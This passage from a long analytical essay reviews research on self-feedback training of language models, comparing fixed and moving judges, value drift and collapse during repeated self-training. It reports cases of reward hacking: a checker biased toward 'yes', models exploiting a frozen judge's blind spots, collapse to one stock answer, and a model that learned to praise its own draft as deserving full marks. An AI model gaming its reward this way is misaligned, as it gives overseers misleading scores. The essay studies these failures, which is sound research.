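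The author may also know something that isn't written down anywhere. Perhaps the repeated error came from a spreadsheet that the manager had sent them. Then the message was unfair as well as harsh, and even a gentle rewrite would blame the wrong person. A model couldn't work this out from the draft, even if it knew every argument ever made about fairness.

Having something at stake also matters because the objector will keep objecting after a polite brush-off. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups that had a member assigned to disagree. Sincere dissent led people to think of more and better solutions, while people facing an assigned opponent tended to think of further support for their original view. A prompt that tells a model to argue the other side creates an assigned opponent.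 The human result may not apply to models, because it probably depends on how people react to someone they believe is sincere, and a model acting as judge might weigh both kinds of objection equally.

Other people can also make us ashamed of a bad argument. In Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus claims that justice is only what benefits the powerful, and blushes when Socrates exposes the weakness of his argument. *Thrasymachus's Blush* (Minozzi and Neblo, 2015) takes the blush as a sign that almost everyone feels accountable to good reasons in front of others. In a training loop, an objection can change the model without shame, but only if it affects the reward.

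An experiment could test whether the disagreement stored in a model's training text can replace a live objector. Researchers would collect answers that the model's judge had approved but that someone affected by them had found fault with. The model would then judge these answers again in three ways: with its usual prompt, with a prompt to state the objections of everyone affected, and with the real objections. If the model found nearly as many faults with the second prompt as with the real objections, the training text would be a good substitute for live objectors in cases of that kind. If it found few, the researchers could check whether the missing objections depended on arguments the model knew but hadn't used, which a better prompt might draw out, or on facts it didn't have, which only a person could supply.

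Hiring human reviewers is the obvious way to get real objections, but it doesn't guarantee them. A reviewer paid to compare two versions of the manager's message has never met the report's author and has nothing to lose if both versions are unfair. Reviewers who share a background may also share a blind spot, like the groups in Colorado. One person who received the message could be more likely to catch this particular error than many reviewers who didn't.

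## Training that changes the judge

Updating a model doesn't change the standards of the people who review its answers, but it may change the model's own standards, because in the simplest kind of self-feedback training the same weights produce both the answers and the verdicts. An update that makes gentle messages more likely can also change how gentle a message has to be to score well, or how many points a message loses for leaving out the error. The next round of training then uses the changed standard.

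### Fixed and moving judges

A fixed judge is a frozen copy of the model and keeps the same standard throughout training, while a moving judge uses the model's current weights, so its standard can change with every update.

Let θ_t be the weights after t updates, π_θt(y | x) the probability that the model then gives answer y to prompt x, and r_θt(x, y) the score it then gives that answer. With a fixed judge, a simple reinforcement learning update is

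θ_(t+1) = θ_t + α E[ r_θ0(x, y) ∇log π_θt(y | x) ]

and with a moving judge it is

θ_(t+1) = θ_t + α E[ r_θt(x, y) ∇log π_θt(y | x) ]

The term ∇log π_θt(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to make answer y more likely. E averages over prompts and the model's current answers, and α sets the size of the step. Answers with higher scores get a bigger push. The formulas differ only in the subscript of r, which is 0 for the frozen judge and t for the current one.

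Neither update aims to change the scores. The program treats each score as a plain number and adjusts the weights only to change which answers the model gives. (If it also adjusted them to raise the scores directly, the model could succeed by learning to give everything full marks.) A moving judge changes as a side effect. After a small update, the score of any answer y′ to a prompt x′ changes by approximately

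⟨∇r_θt(x′, y′), θ_(t+1) − θ_t⟩

The change in the score is zero only if the update is at right angles to the direction that would change the score. That is unlikely when answering and judging rely on some of the same features inside the network. But the formula doesn't determine whether the score will rise or fall, or whether the new judge will be better than the old one.

Young's linear model describes a fixed judge, since training changes the generation direction w but not the constitution's direction v_c. If training changed the judge, v_c would change too, and the condition for improvement could hold in the first round but fail in the tenth.

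Many real systems fall between the two. The judge in Yuan and colleagues' system changed only between training rounds. If an older version of Claude ranks the answers that a newer version learns from, the judge is fixed during that training but may change between generations.

### An invented example

Suppose a model drafts messages like the manager's, and all that matters is their warmth and their clarity about the error, each scored from 0 to 10. An outside scorer weights the two equally, while the model's judge starts with a weight of 0.6 on warmth and 0.4 on clarity. Each round of training makes the messages warmer and vaguer and raises the judge's weight on warmth by 0.1. All the numbers are invented.

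| Round | Warmth | Clarity | Judge's weight on warmth | Model's own score | Original judge's score | Outside score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.7 | 5.85 | 5.8 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.8 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 |

The model's score for its own messages rises from 5.6 to 8.1, while the outside score falls from 6.0 to 4.5. By the end, the messages are very kind but don't mention the error. Keeping the original judge fixed would have limited the damage. That judge wrongly prefers the round 1 messages to the starting messages, but it also prefers them to the round 2 messages, so training with it would have stopped near round 1.

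This result assumes that training pushes the judge further towards warmth. If the first round had lowered the weight on warmth to 0.5, the judge would have preferred the original messages, as the outside scorer did, and the next round could have undone the damage. A judge that changes during training can therefore correct an error it started with, which a fixed judge can't. The model's own scores would rise in both cases, so a developer who watched only those scores couldn't tell whether training was correcting the error or making it worse.

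### Does a moving judge do harm?

The early evidence was mildly encouraging. In Yuan and colleagues' 2024 experiment, the model's agreement with human rankings rose slightly with each round. But the experiment covered only two rounds with a model that is now old, and later researchers had reasons to expect trouble.

*What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026) directly compares a fixed judge with one that changes during training. The judge writes what an answer is missing, and a separate program measures how similar this criticism is to the answer. Greater similarity gives a higher rating, on the theory that a criticism of a nearly complete answer has little new to add. Stranges and Yang trained Llama 3 8B on these ratings. The criticisms came from either a frozen copy of the model or the current version of the model being trained.

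The researchers then had GPT-4o mini compare each trained model's answers with the original model's on 1,000 prompts. It preferred the model trained with the fixed judge 52.0 percent of the time, the one trained with the moving judge 51.3 percent, and one trained on random ratings 49.9 percent. With 1,000 comparisons, chance typically shifts such a figure by about 1.6 points, and none of the differences were statistically significant. Training barely changed the model's win rate with any of the judges, so this experiment had little chance of detecting harm from a moving one. Stranges and Yang hypothesized that a moving judge gives less stable feedback.

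A different problem turned up in longer training. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of the self-rewarding loop with Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o mini score the chosen and rejected answers. The gap between the scores shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two kinds of answer became more alike.

Preference training depends on this contrast. If h_w and h_l are the model's representations of the two answers, the push that a pair gives to the weights is at most proportional to

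‖h_w − h_l‖

which is the distance between them. As the answers converge, the distance approaches zero and the model stops learning from them. Wang and colleagues attribute the convergence to a loss of variety in the model's answers after reinforcement learning.

The gap between chosen and rejected answers can shrink because the model stops writing poor ones, so a smaller gap doesn't show that the answers are bad. The rejected answers did improve along with the chosen ones. The result also doesn't show that the judge got worse, because a fixed judge would have the same problem if all the answers it saw were nearly identical.

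Wang and colleagues' remedy supports this reading. They took rejected answers from the initial model whenever its worst answer scored lower than the current model's worst. They also trained a temporary next version of the model to supply better chosen answers. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B won 29.44 percent of comparisons on a standard test of open-ended answers, compared with 19.69 percent for ordinary self-rewarding. The current model still did all the scoring, so they fixed much of the problem by changing which answers the judge compared, even though the judge could still change during training.

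### Where a frozen judge stalled

Freezing the judge also has a drawback, because the answers it scores keep changing. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* reports that judges trained on the answers of older, weaker models usually have difficulty judging those of newer, stronger ones. Judges that continued to train performed more evenly on old and new answers.

Two papers from August 2026 report that letting the judge change during training improved the result. In *RECURSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to be a better judge. The model receives an answer and a list of criteria, reasons about each criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. A copy of the same model then checks this reasoning and scores it from 0 to 4, and that score is the only reward. The checker therefore has the role that the judge has in an ordinary loop. After each training step, the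 checker receives the model's new weights.

On a set of 100 prompts with human-verified verdicts, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 60.8 to 73.7 percent. With a frozen checker, it never got beyond 62.7 percent. This looks like a clear win for the moving checker, but other comparisons in the paper complicate it:

| Checker | Human-verified set (%) | Medical answers (%) | Choosing the better of two answers (%) | Agreement with people on summaries (correlation) |
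|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.8 | 82.5 | 76.0 | 0.422 |
| Moving, at the chosen stopping point | 73.7 | 85.9 | 79.1 | 0.441 |
| Moving, at the end of training | 75.9 | 82.9 | 77.8 | 0.345 |
| Frozen copy, at its peak | 62.7 | 85.0 | 76.5 | 0.442 |
| Frozen larger model, at its peak | 73.1 | 79.8 | 79.9 | 0.471 |

A larger model that never changed did about as well on the human-verified set as the checker that changed during training. It did better on two of the other tests and much worse on medical answers. So the frozen copy probably did worse partly because it was a weak checker to begin with, and a developer can solve that by using a stronger one.

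Letting the checker change during training also caused harm when training went on too long. Accuracy on the human-verified set kept rising to the end, but all the other scores in the table fell, and agreement with people on summaries ended lower than before training. The human-verified set covers only two or three difficult criteria per prompt. When all the criteria for the same prompts were included, accuracy rose from 92.1 to 95.3 percent and then fell to 89.7. Meanwhile, the checker's own scores became less accurate.

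The researchers therefore used human-verified verdicts to decide when to stop. Let A be the judge's accuracy and e the checker's average error, as a fraction of the largest possible error. They kept the version of the model with the highest value of

V = [A + 2(1 − e)] / 3

The error counts twice because the training compares pairs of scores, and each score can be wrong. These verdicts were never part of the reward, but without them nobody would have known which version to keep.

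One variant of the experiment comes close to the invented example. Instead of a score from 0 to 4, the checker answered yes or no to each criterion, in the same format as the judge. An update that made the model readier to write "yes" as judge then also made it readier to write "yes" as checker, and each "yes" from the checker raised the reward. Liu and colleagues describe the reward as

S = aU + bB + ε

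where U is the quality of the reasoning, B is the tendency to write "yes", and ε is noise. Training can raise S through either U or B. Between steps 10 and 100, the average reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, while accuracy only went from 72.9 to 73.0 percent. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score that training rewards without improving what the score was meant to measure. With the scale from 0 to 4, accuracy rose from 72.4 to 78.7 percent over the same steps.

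Accuracy stayed flat in this variant instead of falling, so it was less harmful than the invented case. But the self-assigned scores rose by half with almost no improvement to justify the increase. The cause was a formatting detail that would have been easy to overlook.

### A judge that didn't learn from its own scores

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model as the judge. One model writes difficult tasks, a second answers them, and the judge scores the answers. All three train in turn. With this setup, the answering model kept improving through ten rounds. When the judge was frozen, the answering model improved at nearly the same rate for three rounds and then levelled off, finishing 1.66 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.44 points lower on open-ended ones.

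The judge improved slightly as well. Its accuracy on an independent test rose from 92.61 to 93.95 percent. Most of the gain came from cases where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, on which accuracy rose from 85.08 to 89.85 percent. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point on easy cases, where the better answer had the more elaborate style.

This is good evidence that a judge can change during training without getting worse. It isn't evidence about a model that learns from its own verdicts, because Chu and colleagues avoided that. They thought training the judge on its own scores might reinforce its biases, so they labelled pairs of answers by how the models had produced them. They ranked the answering model's response above the task-writing model's attempt at the same task, and an answer built from solutions to smaller subtasks above one written in a single attempt.

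These rules weren't always right. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair, it preferred the one built from subtasks only 21.1 percent of the time in the first round. That figure passed 50 percent in the fourth round and later reached 70 to 80 percent. Opus's agreement with the other rule fell from 87.9 percent to about 66 percent as the tasks got harder. Together the rules gave the judge a usable signal throughout, but many pairs in the first few rounds were mislabeled.

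The judges in these four studies received quite different kinds of outside information:

| Study | Judge | What came from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Stranges and Yang | The model itself, frozen or current | Prompts, and a separate program to turn criticisms into ratings |
| Wang and colleagues | The current model | 5,000 example answers and 1,871 examples of judging before the loop began, the latter checked against human ratings |
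| Liu and colleagues | A copy of the current model | Ready-made criteria, answers from a pool of other models, and human-verified verdicts for choosing when to stop |
| Chu and colleagues | A separate reward model, updated each round | The judge's earlier training on preference data, labels based on how answers were made, and test scores for choosing when to stop |

The two papers with the best results for a judge that changed during training both used outside information to decide which version to keep. Without that check, training could have continued past the point where it helped. Liu and colleagues could also easily check whether answers met many of their criteria. One of their prompts required every sentence to begin with the word "highway", which leaves little room for disagreement. People might well disagree about whether a message was unkind, so a developer would find it much harder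 to collect even 100 reliable verdicts on moral questions.

### Values and verdicts

None of these experiments tested whether a judge's moral standards change when a model's values do. *EigenBench (2025)*, a method for ranking models by how well they follow a constitution, assumes that models which follow it better are also better judges of whether others do. It therefore has models judge each other and gives more weight to the verdicts of those that score well. If this assumption is right, a judge that changes with training should get better when training goes well and worse when it goes badly, which would speed up the improvement or the decline.

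*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured how training changes the values in a model's answers. The researchers asked 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, to versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 saved at intervals during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning on example answers changed the models' stances quickly. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a dataset of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when trained on a different dataset.

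Preference training with a standard dataset changed the stances less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the chosen and rejected answers in such datasets usually express similar values, so preferring one to the other teaches the model little about values. When they built a dataset in which the two answers expressed different values, preference training could change the model's stances substantially.

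This matters for Constitutional AI because its principles are supposed to separate answers by their values. A judge applying a principle about kindness will tend to produce the kind of pair of answers that changes a model's stance. Fine-tuning on revised answers, as in the first stage of the method, could also change that stance. But Bhatia and colleagues measured what models said about immigration and abortion, not how they scored other answers on those topics.

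The best evidence that training on one thing can change judgments of another comes from *Prior Prejudice*, a paper by the UIUC Conversational AI Lab. Researchers fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B on biographical documents about a fictional Dr. Soriel Anvik. In one version, 1,002 documents praised him. The training raised or lowered the model's ratings of how persuasive a text was by up to 6 points, depending on what the documents said, though nobody had trained it to judge anything differently. Because Anvik is fictional, the model can't have been learning the truth about him.

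*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) reports an experiment in which models trained to have different characters scored the same stories. The scores depended on the judge's character, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character. Training a model to be warmer might therefore change how it scores everyone's messages without making it strongly favour its own. A developer who tested only for self-preference could miss this change.

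Together, the two experiments make it reasonable to expect that when self-feedback training changes a model's character, its verdicts will change too. But scoring stories isn't the same as judging right and wrong, and neither experiment trained a model on its own verdicts.

### People's standards move too

A person's moral standards can also move without the person noticing. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a survey of moral opinions and used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. Someone who had agreed that governments should not be allowed to monitor email might then see their agreement next to the opposite statement. They then asked the participants to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one of the two reversals, an effect called choice blindness, and many gave coherent arguments for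 the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues reversed people's answers on political issues to test whether those who accept a false answer are just going along with what is on the page. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their attitudes had shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had been asked to give arguments for the answers than among those who had only confirmed them. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result.

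This closely resembles training that changes the judge. The participants were credited with an answer that didn't come from their considered views, gave reasons for it, and afterwards judged the issue differently. But the cause is probably not the same. The participants changed because they believed the answer was theirs and tried to make sense of it, whereas a gradient update changes a model's weights whether or not the model represents the answer as its own. The human result therefore doesn't predict how far a model's standards will move. It does suggest training one copy of a model on its verdicts alone and another on its verdicts with the written reasons, then comparing how much their later judgments change.

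People also have several ways to recover a standard they have lost. The manager may remember that she used to find such messages cruel. She may have old emails in which she apologised for sending one, or a habit of waiting an hour before she replies, which still protects her colleagues after she has forgotten why she adopted it. Her colleagues can tell her that she has changed. None of these is reliable, as the experiments on choice blindness show, but they don't all change when her opinion does.

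A gradient update changes the model's weights, and the model has no separate record of its earlier judgments. It may still be able to state parts of its old ethical standard, and a suitable prompt might elicit them. But this won't happen during training unless someone adds a step for it.

### Consulting an earlier judge

Unlike a person, a developer can bring back the earlier judge exactly as it was, by loading a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights). If the original checkpoint and the current model score the same stored answers, any systematic difference must come from a change in the judge. In the invented example, the original checkpoint would give the messages from round 3 a score of 5.4 and the current model would give them 8.1, so the developer would at least know that the judge had changed.

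Comparing the two checkpoints' judgments can't show which judge is right. The original judge in the example already scored warm answers too highly, and a frozen judge can also become less reliable as answers improve. Settling the disagreement requires a judgment from outside the model. Human reviewers don't need to see every answer, though, and the obvious ones to send them are those on which the two checkpoints disagree most.

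Askell and colleagues write that Anthropic will preserve the weights of all the models it has deployed or used significantly internally, except in extreme cases such as a legal order to delete them. This could help by keeping old judges available, though Anthropic made the promise partly for Claude's wellbeing and not for that purpose. The commitment also wouldn't cover every checkpoint within a training run, where a judge's standard could change unnoticed.

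Another option is to have the model criticise and rewrite each message before sending it, without changing its weights. If this leads to a vague message, the mistake affects only that conversation, and the model judges its messages to the next user by the same standard as before.

A model that is instructed to reflect, but not trained on the results, learns nothing from reflecting. It has to repeat the reflection for every message, which takes time and computing power, and its first drafts never get better. Self-feedback training exists largely to avoid these drawbacks. For moral questions without a reliable outside check, the drawbacks may be worth accepting, because a developer can change or remove an instruction much more easily than they can reverse the effect of thousands of training updates.

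### What a model's approval of its values is worth

If training can change a model's standards, it can also change what the model thinks of those standards. Suppose a developer trains a model on a constitution, asks whether it endorses the constitution, and hears that it does. How much this should reassure anyone depends on the ratio

P(endorses | the values are right) / P(endorses | the values are wrong)

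If training would produce approval whether the values were right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the approval is almost worthless as evidence. Suppose a model would endorse its constitution 98 percent of the time if the values in it were right and 95 percent of the time if they were wrong. A developer who initially thought the values were as likely to be right as wrong should raise the probability that they are right from 50 percent to only 50.8 percent after the model endorses them.

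On the same invented numbers, disagreement would be much more informative. The model would object 2 percent of the time if the values were right and 5 percent of the time if they were wrong, so an objection should lower the probability that the values are right to about 29 percent. An objection could still come from a flaw in the model, but it is worth investigating because training on the constitution makes objections less likely.

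Askell and colleagues' main practical reason for wanting Claude to endorse its values is that they think values imposed from outside are likely to give way under pressure. This is a sensible reason, but bad values would also be harder to dislodge if the model sincerely held them.

Anthropic doesn't treat Claude's agreement with the constitution as a substitute for checking. It warns that models may come out of training with mistaken beliefs or flawed values, "possibly without even being aware of this themselves", and says that humans need to keep enough oversight to correct such errors. Anthropic also trained the Claude models that commented on the constitution, so their approval isn't independent. Their arguments can still be useful, because a person can assess them on their merits.

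People are in a somewhat similar position. Someone brought up to believe that frankness is a form of respect will probably approve of frankness when they think about it, and for the same reason, their approval is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if they have lived among people who disagree and seriously considered changing their mind. The nearest equivalent for a model would be endorsement that doesn't depend on which values it was trained to have.

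Researchers could test whether training changes how a model judges its own values by training two copies on constitutions that conflict on one point, such as whether frankness or kindness comes first. They would then show each copy the arguments for both sides and ask it to reflect on the conflict. If each copy endorsed its own constitution, its approval would show only how it had been trained. If both reached the same view, they would have done so despite opposite training on that point, though both might have picked up the view from the same pretraining text.

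## What repetition does to small errors

The manager might reread her message two or three times in an evening and think about it again on the way to work. A training run repeats its cycle of answering, judging and updating hundreds of times, and each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. An effect too small to notice in one round can therefore determine the run's final result.

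### An effect of two percent

The following recursion is an illustration, and real training is messier. Let e_t be the share of a model's answers that have some fault after t rounds, and suppose each round multiplies that share by the same number m:

e_(t+1) = m e_t, so e_t = mᵗ e_0

If 5 percent of the answers are faulty at the start, two values of m on either side of 1 lead to these results:

| m | After 5 rounds | After 100 rounds |
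|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.10 times the error (5.5% of answers) | 7.2 times the error (36%) |
| 0.98 | 0.90 times the error (4.5%) | 0.13 times the error (0.7%) |

A researcher who checked 1,000 answers after five rounds would expect 55 faulty ones in the first case and 45 in the second, compared with 50 at the start. Chance alone typically shifts such a count by about seven, so the researcher would probably report that training had no effect on the fault.

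Whether m is above or below 1 matters more than how far it is from 1. With m = 1.01, the error still grows sevenfold, but it takes 200 rounds instead of 100. Halving the effect only delays the growth, while moving m from just above 1 to just below it makes the error shrink. Yuan and colleagues' experiment had two rounds, too few to tell these cases apart.

In real training, m wouldn't stay constant. A fault may become easier to spot as it gets more common, and updates that alter the judge can raise or lower m. Training can also introduce new faults. If each round removes 2 percent of the existing faults but adds 0.1 percentage points of new ones, the share settles at 0.1/0.02 = 5 percent.

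### Training on the majority answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran a self-training loop long enough to see its effect reverse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. At each step the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and each solution whose answer matched the majority's earned a reward of 1. Six hundred steps use about 300,000 solutions.

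The researchers trained separate copies of the model on three sets of problems and tested them on competition problems from outside those sets. For two of the sets, the best accuracy was about the same as after training on the true answers, and roughly double that of the untrained model.

The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy again rose at first about as fast as it did with the true answers. It peaked at roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75 percent of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached, and then fell, while training on true answers kept slowly improving the model. Someone who had stopped at step 300 could have concluded that the model didn't need the true answers.

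At 16 problems a step, one pass through DAPO takes nearly 1,100 steps, so the decline began before the model had seen every problem once. One of the easier sets also led to a decline, but only after more than two passes.

As accuracy fell, the reward the model earned from its own majority votes jumped. Its KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far the probabilities of its answers have moved, also jumped. When the researchers read the outputs, they found almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem.

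The reward explains this behaviour. Let p_a be the probability that the model gives final answer a to a problem. With many attempts, the average reward approaches

max_a p_a

which reaches its highest value, 1, when the model always gives the same answer. Any answer will do. A model that solves every problem earns full reward, and so does a model that answers "7" to everything. Answering "7" requires no mathematics, and a single habit raises the reward on all the problems together.

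The model also can't recover once all 32 of its answers to a problem match. The update weights each solution by its reward minus the average reward for that problem. When all the answers match, every reward is 1 and the average is 1, so every weight is zero.

### How the errors grew

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports an experiment that isolates the cause by comparing training on true answers, on majority answers, and on majority answers with the wrong ones left out. Training on all the majority answers improved the model and then rapidly made it worse, but leaving out the wrong ones kept performance stable. The majority answers were right less and less often before the sharp decline. In the recursion, this means m was above 1 for the wrong answers.

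Methods other than voting show the same decline. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested rewards based on agreement between answers and rewards based on the model's confidence. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, and the unsupervised kind doesn't use correct answers.) Performance rose and then fell with every method. Only the timing of the fall varied, and it depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices.

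The explanation from He and colleagues is sharpening, in which training strengthens a model's existing preferences without adding knowledge. This helps where the model's confidence correlates with being right and does great damage where it doesn't. Chen and colleagues describe a similar effect without training. In their study of literary translation with nine models, revision mostly moved drafts towards the reviser's own habits instead of correcting errors.

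Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*. They rewarded a model only for its own confidence, and it did as well in mathematics as a model trained on true answers. Its training also carried over better to writing code. But He and colleagues include this kind of reward among those that improve performance at first and then degrade it. The two papers are compatible if the successful runs ended before the decline.

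Training on more problems can make the collapse worse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only 30 problems, it settled on one answer per problem in nearly every case, and accuracy stayed high. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers an explanation. With N training problems, the pull towards each problem's own majority answer is proportional to 1/N. A habit shared across problems grows at a rate proportional to λ², where λ is the strength of the coupling between problems, and this rate doesn't depend on N. With 30 problems, the model settles on separate answers before the shared habit takes over, but with thousands, the habit can take over first.

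A real network still lost accuracy when it was kept from favoring one particular answer, because another shared habit grew in its place. This could matter for moral training, which uses thousands of varied prompts. Bai and colleagues' overtrained models, which attached the same soothing phrases to most of their replies, look like a milder case, but they were trained on a different kind of reward, so the cause may differ.

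He and colleagues also exclude the method of Yuan and colleagues from their study. A judge that reads an answer and applies a scoring guide can reject an answer that has nothing to do with the question, so one stock reply should be less likely to score well with such a judge than under a majority vote.

### Convincing a judge that reads the answers

Such a judge can still reward the wrong thing. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models on school arithmetic problems, with another model as judge. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and its confidence that the final answer was right became the reward. The experiment shows how repetition affects a judge's existing mistakes, though it isn't self-feedback training, because the judge was a separate model and stayed frozen.

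Wang tried 12 pairings of model and judge. The judges accepted more answers after training in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded this, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. These are some of the results for the larger model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, over 150 steps:

| Source of the reward | Accuracy on new problems (%) | New answers the judge accepted (%) |
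|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61 → 43 | 78 → 99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61 → 44 | 65 → 93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61 → 59 | 69 → 90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61 → 61 | 66 → 78 |
| Correct answers | 61 → 65 | no judge |

The control run with correct answers shows that this model could have improved. For the smaller model, even correct answers produced no detectable gain, so we can't attribute its lack of progress to the judges. Wang didn't rule out small improvements.

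The first row comes closest to a model judging itself, since the judge and author were the same size and from the same family. This combination was one of the worst, but a small judge from a different Qwen generation did about as badly. The judge's weakness is therefore a more likely cause than its belonging to the same family as the author.

The 7-billion-parameter judge, the strongest in the table, accepted a solution in which every step was correct until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Someone skimming the outputs would see nothing unusual in such an answer. In the pairing with the small judge from another Qwen generation, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were about as long as those it rejected, and Wang saw no strange strings of text.

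*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a condition for when an unreliable judge will do harm:

J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

If J is positive, training drives out wrong answers and the judge's mistakes only slow it down, but if J is negative, wrong answers take over. In experiments on programming tasks with artificially added mistakes, the change occurred at J = 0, as predicted. This is a tested counterpart to the recursion, with J = 0 corresponding to m = 1.

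However, a positive J at the start does not guarantee that training will work. Wang set the acceptance threshold so that each judge initially accepted 80 percent of right answers. At that threshold, the judge in the first row also accepted 56 percent of wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 18 points even though J started at 0.24. In the last third of the run, the judge accepted 98 percent of wrong answers, although its weights had never changed. Training had moved the model towards the kind of wrong answer that this judge couldn't detect.

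The condition works best when mistakes are random, but a judge's mistakes usually follow a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examines patterned mistakes, such as accepting any answer that contains a certain keyword. Depending on the pattern, they can slow training, stop progress before the model reaches the level it otherwise could, or make the true score rise and then fall. A moral judge that is too easily satisfied by considerate phrasing would make patterned mistakes. The average error rate at the start of training wouldn't show how far the model could exploit them.

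### Collapse with correct rewards

Long training can fail even when the reward is accurate. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) describes severe failures late in training in models that trained on checked answers, and traces them to the loss of distinct ways of reasoning about a problem. The researchers could see the model relying more heavily on a few strategies before its accuracy collapsed. Their remedy stops any one strategy from dominating the training updates.

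A checker gives every correct solution the same reward, so the reward does nothing to preserve a rarer method. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) adds that training has no direct measure of how reliably a model solves a problem, only the fraction of attempts that succeed, such as 7/8 or 8/8. A model with a 90 percent chance of success on each attempt would get all eight right 43 percent of the time, and would then appear to have nothing left to learn on that problem.

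The questions a model trains on can get worse, as well as its answers. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied models that write their own mathematics questions. Over successive rounds, more of the questions were invalid, and later ones repeated the same mathematics in different words. Keeping only the questions on which the model's answers agreed raised the share of invalid ones further. If a model invented its own moral dilemmas, a developer would have similar reason to check them, because a dilemma on which the model always gives the same answer may be badly posed.

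### Sixty runs from one model

If small effects accumulate, chance differences between two runs might accumulate too. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, October 2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, set its own reward. The model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, AI risk and moral dilemmas. After each answer, a program asked it for a reward from 0 to 9 without giving criteria. In half of the runs, the program also told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself.

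Zhong ran this 60 times, for 600 steps each. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but each had a different random seed. The models ended up describing themselves quite differently. Some claimed to have human feelings, one took up a political party's line, and one produced hyphenated nonsense. Another learned to call its answer a complete draft that deserved full marks.

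Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen and always denied having feelings. Afterwards, some versions identified themselves as Llama 3 or as the Guardian Angel of China. The model is Qwen, so the versions that changed their answer got worse, at least on that question.

Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project and didn't test which design choices mattered. Many of the trained models tended to answer "yes" to any question, so a "yes" to having feelings may mean very little. Zhong therefore repeated the comparison without the models that said "yes" too often.

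The model's ratings may help explain why chance mattered so much. In a test before training, the model gave a number in only 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those numbers were 9. Training compared 16 answers to the same prompt at a time. The usual version of the algorithm divides the differences between rewards by their standard deviation, so if 15 answers get a 9 and one gets an 8, it pushes the lone answer down exactly as hard as if that answer had got a 0. An almost arbitrary one-point difference can therefore set the direction of an update, and the updated model gives the later ratings.

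Philosophers have worried about a similar problem in people. On one view, people ought to value whatever they would value after ideal reflection, with full information and unlimited time. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith objects that there may be many ways to idealise a person, and that they may lead the same person to different values. Even the order in which someone encounters the arguments could affect the result. If nothing makes one result the right one, the person still has to choose between them, which ideal reflection was supposed to make unnecessary.

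Zhong's experiment is a concrete example of this concern, because the runs diverged even though the prompts came in the same order. But it is poor evidence about ideal reflection, because the model had no new information, no arguments to consider and no standard to apply. A much more capable model with a good constitution might end up in nearly the same place every time. The experiment does show that a developer would need several runs, not one, to find out where a model's self-assessment naturally leads.

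### A proof of convergence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* takes the opposite view and offers mathematical guarantees that repetition helps when the reward is the model's own log-probability for an answer. The proofs rely on a quantity called the policy condition number:

κ = E[1 / π(y\* | x)]

where y\* is the model's most likely answer to prompt x and E averages over prompts. A model that gives its favourite answers a probability of 1/4 has κ = 4, while one that is certain of them has κ = 1.

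The paper first proves that a single round can fail if the starting model is too unsure. For some hard problems and a training set of n examples, the failure rate is at least on the order of

√(κ_0 log|Π| / n)

where κ_0 is the starting value of κ and |Π| is the number of models that training could choose from. Repetition then removes this obstacle. The influence of κ_0 shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/√n. A model that started out unsure can therefore still become stable.

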